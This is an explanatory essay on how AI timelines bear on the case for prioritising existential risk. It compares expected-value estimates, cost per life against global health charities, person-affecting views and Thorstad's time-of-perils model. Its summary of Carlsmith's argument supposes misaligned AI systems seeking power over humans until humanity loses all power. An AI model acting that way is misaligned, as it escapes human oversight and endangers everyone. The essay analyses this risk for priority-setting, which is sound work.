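# AI timelines and the case for prioritising existential risk: what depends on them, and how strong the evidence is

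## What is the case for prioritising existential risk, and where do AI timelines enter it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or work, prioritise reducing these risks over other causes, and many of them think the largest comes from artificial intelligence (AI). The case for prioritising these risks combines moral claims, chiefly about people who do not exist yet, with empirical claims about what might go wrong and what anyone can do about it. The empirical claims include a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which some versions of the argument depend on heavily and others hardly at all.

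The standard account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity goes extinct, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reaches it with good prospects and then permanently ruins them. Technological maturity is his term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. By humanity he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a future of very different descendants need not be a catastrophe. A dictatorship that could never be removed might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. A war that killed half the world's population would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

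Prioritising a problem means giving it the next unit of money or work ahead of other problems, so the case for doing so must show more than that the problem deserves attention. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism, roughly, as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. Discussions of both views usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives.

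### The classic argument

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill, and the philosopher Toby Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020) argue along similar lines. With the hidden steps written out, the argument runs:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now. (Empirical.)
2. A good life counts for as much whenever someone lives it, and it is better that future people exist than that they do not. (Moral.)
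3. Some events would end or ruin that future for good, and they have a real chance of happening. (Empirical.)
4. Work that people could do now would lower that chance. (Empirical.)
5. Expected value is the right way to compare options, even when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes immense. (Moral in a broad sense: it is a rule for choosing, and no observation could settle it.)
6. So work that reduces existential risk has very high expected value, higher than the best use of the same resources for near-term benefit.

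In his most cautious estimate of the size of the future, Bostrom assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (one part in a hundred million) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ and their low estimate is 10¹⁸. The most restricted, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, never creates conscious digital minds, and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The larger figures come almost entirely from unlikely but enormous futures. A 50% chance of no future at all would only halve the expected number of lives, whereas a 1% credence in a trillion people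 per century for 100 million years would multiply the restricted estimate by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with readers who distrust such calculations, so they carry the smaller figures through their analysis too.

The case for prioritising existential risk needs a moral premise, because the number of possible future people cannot by itself show that their existence matters. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley begin with the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist, then add the moral claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Bostrom's simplified framework assumes more: that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or will exist only because of our choices. He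 illustrates what follows with Derek Parfit's thought experiment, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much worse, because it would remove the rest of human history.

Bostrom thinks natural hazards contribute little to existential risk, since humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He places most of the risk in technologies that humanity has no such record of surviving, including advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. He reports that people who have examined the matter typically estimate the risk this century at 10% to 20%, though their estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler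 and Harris, 2020), Ord put the total for this century at about one in six. He sees the century as part of a dangerous period (Carl Sagan's "time of perils") that he expects to last a few centuries at most.

The clearest evidence that people can reduce existential risks comes from tracking asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill describe the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996. By 2012, it had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI, and they rely on estimates instead.

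To rank an option with "very high expected value", one needs an alternative to compare it with. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out the nets' effects on the far future. They also grant that the treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to their case. Critics call it fanaticism to choose a tiny chance of an enormous payoff over much more likely but smaller benefits.

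### The four factors

For AI, the value of a unit of work is a product of four numbers:

V = A × C × S × L

*A* is the chance that advanced AI arrives in the period under discussion. *C* is the conditional risk, the probability of existential catastrophe if people build such AI. *S* is the share of that risk that the unit of work removes, and *L* is the value of what the work saves, measured here in lives.

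Ord's well-known 10% estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century is the product of the first two. He told Wiblin and Koehler that he saw about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that this estimate already allows for a serious effort to prevent that outcome. Without that effort, Ord's estimate would be higher.

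Greaves and MacAskill use a single probability to cover both the chance that advanced AI arrives and the risk of catastrophe if it does. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, which they regard as highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. At the same rate, $100 would reduce the risk by one in a trillion. That reduction is worth a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. Even the restricted figure is 4,000 times the number of lives that $100 spent on bednets would save.

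The 1% figure is the least certain input. Greaves and MacAskill offered it in 2021, when by their account only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. We should expect an extra billion dollars to achieve less in a field that already has more money.

Three of the four factors look purely empirical, but the conditional risk includes a moral judgment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out an influential argument by Joe Carlsmith that shows this. Its premises concern the world by 2070. Two are about arrival: it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Three more are about conditional risk: systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, some misaligned systems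 will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power. The last premise is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that someone could accept the other premises and still deny this one, for example by holding that extra happy lives do not make the world better.

### Where a timeline enters

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. People call a timeline short when much of the probability lies within about ten years. Forecasters use different levels of capability. Greaves and MacAskill write about superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, while others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because experts persistently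 disagree, most people should hold a broad distribution, neither short nor long.

The timeline directly determines *A*, and how much that matters depends on the length of the period. In 2020 Ord gave even odds of arrival within the century. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is likely a decade away. Suppose such a view raises the chance of arrival this century from 50% to 95%. With a conditional risk of 20%, the risk for the century rises from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. The change over the next ten years is far larger. A 50% chance spread evenly over a century is about 5% per decade, so a 50% chance of arrival within ten years is ten times as high.

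The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's 1% per $1 billion and their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives in every row, and varies the other inputs. The two ten-year rows are illustrations that keep Ord's conditional risk.

| Inputs | Arrival (*A*) | Conditional risk (*C*) | *A* × *C* | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, one century | merged | merged | 0.1% | 100 |
| Ord in 2020, one century | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10,000 |
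| Ten years, Ord's 2020 odds spread evenly | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Ten years, short timeline | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Bednets, for comparison | – | – | – | 0.025 |

Every AI row comes out far ahead of bednets, including the one with a 5% chance of arrival. None of Greaves and MacAskill's figures requires a short timeline, because their calculation gives the same result whether the danger falls in the first or last decade of the century they consider.

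A timeline also affects the other three factors. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on controlling such systems lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On those numbers, which he calls very uncertain, the risk would be 40% if superintelligence arrived in 2032 and 10% if it arrived in 2062. Shorter timelines would then raise both the chance that superintelligence arrives and the risk of catastrophe if it does.

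Its effect on *S* is harder to determine. If dangerous systems come soon, research on today's methods is more likely to apply to them, but there is less time to do it. *L* depends on what else happens in the meantime. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks here. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world is exposed to it, whereas a step risk comes all at once with a single transition, such as the first superintelligence. A longer wait for AI leaves more time for other catastrophes to happen first. Changing the date will therefore probably change more than one number in the product.

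### Attention, more attention, or first place

People often conflate three claims of very different strength: that AI risk deserves attention, that it deserves much more than it gets, and that it should be the top priority. The first claim requires only that the probability of catastrophe is not negligible. The second also requires showing that present efforts fall well short. The third requires comparing the next unit of money or work spent on AI risk with the same unit spent on anything else, and that comparison depends on all four factors.

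The best-known public declaration on the subject is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement describes mitigating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but it does not rank these risks or give a date or probability. Thorstad reads it as a call for increased attention. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for the same level of effort that the world has given to nuclear war, which would be a large increase. Someone could sign the statement while expecting advanced AI to be eighty years away, or while preferring to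 give their next $100 to bednets.

The philosophers go further, though with qualifications that are easy to miss. An earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Bostrom (2011), was titled *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, while the later title has only "global priority". In the later version, Bostrom still argues for putting existential risk first, writing that reducing it should be a dominant consideration whenever we act from impersonal concern for humankind. His rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends.

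Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism only at the current margin. They are not sure it would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

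Much of the hostility to the 2023 statement came from people who took it to mean that AI risk should come first. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) report the AI researcher Mark Riedl's objection that research funding and attention are limited, so a focus on extinction implies that present harms do not count. They answer that taking an unlikely risk seriously need not divert attention from immediate ones, and that an organisation can acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now. This is a fair defence of the claim that AI risk deserves attention, but it gives little support to the claim that AI risk should come first. Riedl's point about scarcity holds against that second claim, because the next $100 can go to only one cause.

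Whether AI risk takes priority in that comparison depends a good deal on whose lives one counts. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* calls the importance of reducing extinction risk, relative to other good causes, "highly sensitive" to whether it matters that people exist in the future. If it does matter, *L* is at least 10¹⁴ on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, and AI risk can take priority even when the other factors are small. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, *L* is more than ten thousand times smaller, and the case for prioritising AI risk depends far more on how likely advanced AI is to arrive within their lifetimes.

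## Does the case hold if only people alive today count?

Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten everyone's life within a few decades has reason to worry about it even without considering the far future. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made this argument to other effective altruists in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a report in which Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Given those estimates, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know" if you are under about 50. He saw no need to start by asking people whether they value their descendants in the year 30,000 as highly as themselves.

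In the post, Alexander thought that people who care about the next hundred years and people who care about the next million would rarely choose differently in practice. To test that claim, we need to leave future people out of the calculation. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it values making people happy but gives little or no value to creating happy people (Lewis, 2018, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*). The strictest version counts only people alive now.

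Alexander granted that the two groups could disagree. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A donor who ignores future generations should be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that real choices look like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million, and he thought that $30 million spent on existential risk would probably achieve much more than that. At the same rate, reducing the risk by a whole percentage point would cost $300 billion, so his argument holds only if the true cost is well below that.

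### What governments would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for this century of 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI, they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

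They then propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support the second figure with a thought experiment rather than data, asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

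Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a dollar value on lives saved using what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount that at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion against a cost of $400 billion. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 points. Using that guess, along with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

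The case depends very little on people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their estimate of the benefit is therefore still about $517 billion if only those Americans count.

The calculation also does not require a short timeline. It spreads the risk evenly over the century, which leaves only about one percentage point for AI in the coming decade. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the critical period for AI may be more than ten years away, in which case even that figure would be too high. A short timeline would make the benefit much larger.

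However, passing this test is much easier than being the best way to do good. At the conservative estimate, the package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. Counting everyone in the world, it saves at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, or $16,000 on the best guess of 0.5 points. A government that routinely spends millions to save one citizen should fund it, but a donor who can save a child for a few thousand dollars should not, unless some parts of the package save lives far more cheaply than the whole. The AI work might be one of those parts, since it accounts for at most $10 billion, but Shulman and Thornley do not estimate its effect separately.

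An economic model of AI risk alone supports a similar conclusion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He runs ten million simulations with varied inputs, giving no weight to future generations. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

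Those percentages are hard to reconcile with his own inputs. In his central case, Americans spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about $134,000 each, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person. The $100,000 figure avoids this problem, but it is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of the risk their money would remove.

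### The price of a percentage point

Donors need a tougher comparison, such as global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates the average cost of saving a life through each programme it recommends. *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets.

Eight billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Saving that many through the charities GiveWell recommends would cost between $280 billion and $440 billion, if the charities could grow that much without becoming less effective. Existential risk work therefore saves present lives more cheaply than these charities only if it can lower extinction risk by a percentage point for less than that.

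The price of a percentage point depends on two guesses. If *k* is the cost of removing one hundredth of the risk, and *R* is the size of the risk, then

cost of one percentage point = *k* / *R*

For example, if spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, so a full percentage point costs $10 billion. A comment on Lewis's post uses these numbers. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century from all causes, and that spending $1 billion a year throughout the century would remove a hundredth of it.

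The forecaster Eli Lifland collected estimates for several causes in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022). For AI, he started from an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last 30 years and took the total risk from Ord. The table shows these guesses beside the one Greaves and MacAskill used in their calculation, and divides each by 80 million lives.

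| Estimate | Cost of removing 1% of the risk (*k*) | Size of the risk (*R*) | Cost of one percentage point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on Lewis's post | $1 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $125 |
| Lifland, AI only | $3 billion | 10% | $30 billion | $375 |
| GiveWell charities (the tie) | – | – | $280–440 billion | $3,500–5,500 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI only | $1 billion | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $12,500 |
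| Lewis, all extinction risks | $100 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | $125,000 |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, and the tie falls in the middle. All of these prices depend on somebody's judgment of *k*, because nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction with or without an extra billion dollars of research. Lifland could not tell whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or a full percentage point. He chose the first reading as more reasonable, but the second would cut the price of AI work to a tenth. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a low risk, and Lewis also called his inputs conservative, so the true price may well be lower than their estimates.

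Lifland also reports a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, or $125 to $1,250 per life. These figures are a standard for accepting projects and don't show that any project meets it.

Each point of risk reduction probably costs more as total spending rises. A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that the first $1 billion would be very cost-effective, but expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, by which point an extra dollar might achieve 10 to 100 times less. That would raise Lifland's figure of $30 billion per point to between $300 billion and $3 trillion. The low end is roughly as cost-effective as global health spending, and the high end is clearly worse. Lifland thought such a decline was plausible but not obvious, because research on AI risk is so young that there may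 be no easy gains to make first.

### What a later date costs the argument

A count of lives lost gives an 80-year-old and a newborn equal weight. If we instead count the years of life that a catastrophe would take from people alive today, its date matters a great deal, because each year some of them die of other causes and the rest have less time left.

The following arithmetic is only an illustration. Suppose that the remaining life-years of today's population are spread evenly between 0 and 80. If everyone dies *T* years from now, a person who had *r* years left loses *r* − *T* of them, or nothing if *r* is smaller than *T*. Averaging over the population gives a loss per person of

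(80 − *T*)² / 160

The last column of the table adjusts the break-even point with GiveWell's charities for years of life. It assumes that each life those charities save is worth the full 80 years, because they mainly protect young children.

| Catastrophe in | Average loss per living person | Spending per percentage point at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 40 years | $140–220 billion |
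| 5 years | 35 years | $120–190 billion |
| 20 years | 22.5 years | $80–125 billion |
| 50 years | 5.6 years | $20–30 billion |
| 80 years | 0 | nothing |

Real populations are less regular than the formula assumes, but it is still roughly accurate. In a population of constant size, it implies that people alive today would account for 77% of the life-years lost in a catastrophe ten years from now. Shulman and Thornley estimate about 80% for the United States, using population projections.

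A moderate delay weakens the case but does not defeat it. People alive today would lose more than half as many years of life in a catastrophe 20 years from now as in one today. In a catastrophe 50 years from now they would lose about a seventh as many, and even at Lifland's optimistic price of $30 billion, reducing the risk would be only about as cost-effective as the charities.

The effect of timing is clear from two forecasts that give the same 10% chance of catastrophe, where one spreads the danger evenly over the next ten years and the other over the next hundred. The first reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by about 3.5 years, and the second by about 1.1. Someone who cares mostly about the size of the long-run future would see little difference between them, but for someone who counts only living people, the first is more than three times as bad.

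In 2018, Lewis estimated that reducing existential risk costs between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. He called this good value by the standard of health spending in rich countries, though worse than the best global health programmes. His estimate covers a single year's spending, and he warned that the same investment ten years later would look worse to someone who counts only people alive at the start.

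He also pointed out that not all person-affecting views are so strict. Someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer seems to wrong the people it eventually kills, although none of them exists yet. A view that counts everyone alive when a catastrophe happens can count all the deaths it causes, however late it comes, and leaves out only the later generations who would never be born. On such views, the case depends much less on a short timeline, but these views already give some weight to future people.

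### Is AI risk still the best buy?

Lifland's main objection is that a cost per life below GiveWell's is not enough to rank existential risk first. He compares it with the best alternatives he can find, the strongest of which is work to improve the lives of animals. Using another writer's estimate that such work may be ten times as effective as global health, he estimates that it costs $450 per equivalent of one human life saved. The corresponding figures are $375 for reducing AI risk, $1,000 for preventing pandemics and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. He thinks differences of 10 or even 100 times are within the margin of error for such estimates, so he regards all these causes as roughly equal if future people do not count.

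The figure for animals is as sensitive to assumptions as the one for AI, since it depends heavily on how one weighs a chicken's suffering against a human life. Readers who give animals little weight can set that alternative aside, while those who give them more might rank it well above AI risk. Lifland's argument shows that once we leave out future generations, the estimates are too uncertain to establish that AI risk leads the alternatives, though it does not show that AI risk ranks below them.

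Lifland also replies to Alexander that paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is the same rate as paying $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points, which is only three times the most that the proposed fund would pay. He thinks estimates this rough could easily be wrong by that much, so Alexander should not have assumed that $30 million would buy a far larger reduction. Lifland accepts that existential risk work passes cost-benefit tests based on American lives, but he says effective altruists should compare it with the best opportunities anywhere in the world.

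Replying under Lifland's post, Alexander questioned whether such calculations could settle anything. He said that anyone doing a full calculation for AI risk would have to decide, for example, whether to count the end of all animal suffering as a benefit of extinction. He added that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table. His own view was based on the idea that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that this idea was missing from the original post. The idea also goes beyond concern for people alive today, since it gives weight to something other than their deaths.

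Many people might accept that extra weight. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The commenter who predicted falling returns thought putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. That is a substantial moral commitment, but even 100 times the present generation is less than a hundredth of the 10¹⁴ lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate.

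Effective altruists argued over the same point in 2025. Some held that the danger only has to be close enough in time to justify prioritising existential risk. One of them had used a 50-year horizon in 2020 to be cautious and would now use ten years. Others said that parents who believe AI could soon kill their children need no moral theory to care about it. Their opponents agreed with that but said it didn't answer the question. They argued that the risk is worth a great deal of effort because it is near, but that the next dollar might still do more good if spent on animals or global health.

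The defenders suggested that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars per year of delay. This price is also unmeasured, since no one has shown that spending that much would buy a year's delay. If the estimate were right, it would settle the comparison. Each year of healthy life would cost about a dollar if catastrophe were otherwise certain, or nearer ten dollars if the risk were 10%. Saving a child's life for $4,000 and gaining 80 years costs $50 per year.

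Shulman and Thornley observe that a safer world is in many people's self-interest, but working for one is in very few people's, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. For someone who is purely self-interested, fear for their own life is a good reason to want governments to act, but a weaker reason to give up a career or a large part of their income.

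### Catastrophes that leave people alive

All the calculations so far concern mass death, but an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Under a permanent dictatorship, a person-affecting view could count the harm to people alive now, but nearly all of the loss would fall on people not yet born. Stagnation at a comfortable level of technology might not harm living people much. In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill says that much of the future's potential value is at risk from people learning to control AI and then using it to lock in bad values. Someone who counts only present lives has much less reason to work on preventing this.

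Ignoring future people also changes the order of the remaining risks. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority for someone counting only living people than for a longtermist. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are a lower priority, because they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges out of what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

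MacAskill called the agreement between near-term and long-term concern "a very fragile state of affairs". If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined only to protect themselves might leave. He also feared that some of them would decide they personally had more to gain than to lose from advanced AI, and push to build it faster.

Four years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out a version of that second argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Counting only existing people, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and a successful superintelligence might greatly extend and improve their lives. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 400 if it went well. Building it would then raise their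 average life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death was below 90%.

Bostrom's models are more careful than this, allowing for progress in safety and for extra years of life mattering less to people who already have many. He still finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper omits other important factors and that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

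In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom both take the interests of living people seriously, but they disagree about whether faster AI development would serve those interests. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, safety research that causes no delay is still valuable because it raises the chance that people now alive will benefit from AI. A pause is harder to justify on those assumptions, since some of these people would die waiting.

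## If future generations count, does the case still rest on a forecast about AI?

If future generations count in full, at least 10¹⁴ lives are at stake on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, but those people will exist only if humanity survives for a very long time. Many who fear a catastrophe this century expect new technology to cause it, and later centuries will bring more new technology. If those centuries are all as dangerous as ours, humanity will probably die out before most of the 10¹⁴ are born, even if it survives this century.

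In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord. He keeps the moral premises of the classic argument, counting future lives fully and ranking options by expected value. He still finds that, on many assumptions, reducing the danger is worth less the more dangerous the world is.

### The value of a safer century

In the simplest version of the model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

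*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus that of the future after it. The gain is therefore

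*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction yields the same gain whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but the future is then worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain no more than *v*.

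It might seem fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. But that weakens the case for anyone who thinks the risk is high, because the same cut is then worth less. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, or 10¹⁴ lives in total. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century adds five centuries on average, or 50 billion lives. That is about six times the number of people alive today and a two-thousandth of the restricted estimate. On their assumption of a 0.1% risk from AI, spending $100 on reducing that risk then saves 0.05 lives in expectation instead of 100. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025. With Ord's 10% risk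 from AI, $100 spent on reducing it saves five lives.

AI risk still comes out ahead on both sets of figures, so the model does not show that other causes should come first. But a two-to-one lead depends entirely on the guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI, and a small error in that guess would reverse it. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at the current margin, but he rejects the claim that its value is astronomical.

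Letting the value of each century grow helps the case less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, the gain is 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5*v*, and with the cube it is 60.5*v*. Value would grow roughly with the cube if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, but they would have to start soon, because humanity is unlikely to last long at 20% risk per century. If value is constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in this century and every later one gains only 0.56*v*.

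Critics have replied that a technologically mature civilisation might quickly become millions or billions of times more valuable than ours by using much more of the sun's energy. Even a few centuries of such a civilisation would contain an enormous number of lives. This is a real gap in the simple model, but so much growth within a few centuries would probably require advanced AI.

### What changes if the danger ends

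The time of perils hypothesis offers another way out. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose that the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries, including this one, and *q* per century after that. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

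The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The rest is the benefit afterwards, which equals the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of a safe future.

If the risk is 20% a century for ten centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.02 to the chance of surviving it. The chance of surviving the next nine is 0.8⁹, or about 0.134, and the safe future is worth 9,999*v*. Multiplying the three gives 26.8*v*, and the benefit during the dangerous period adds 0.09*v*. The table gives the gain for other combinations, with *r* and *f* unchanged. Thorstad's own table starts at two centuries, so the one-century column comes from applying the same formula.

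| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger never ends, the gain is 0.1*v*. If it lasts 50 centuries, the gain is hardly any larger, because humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of outliving the danger. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

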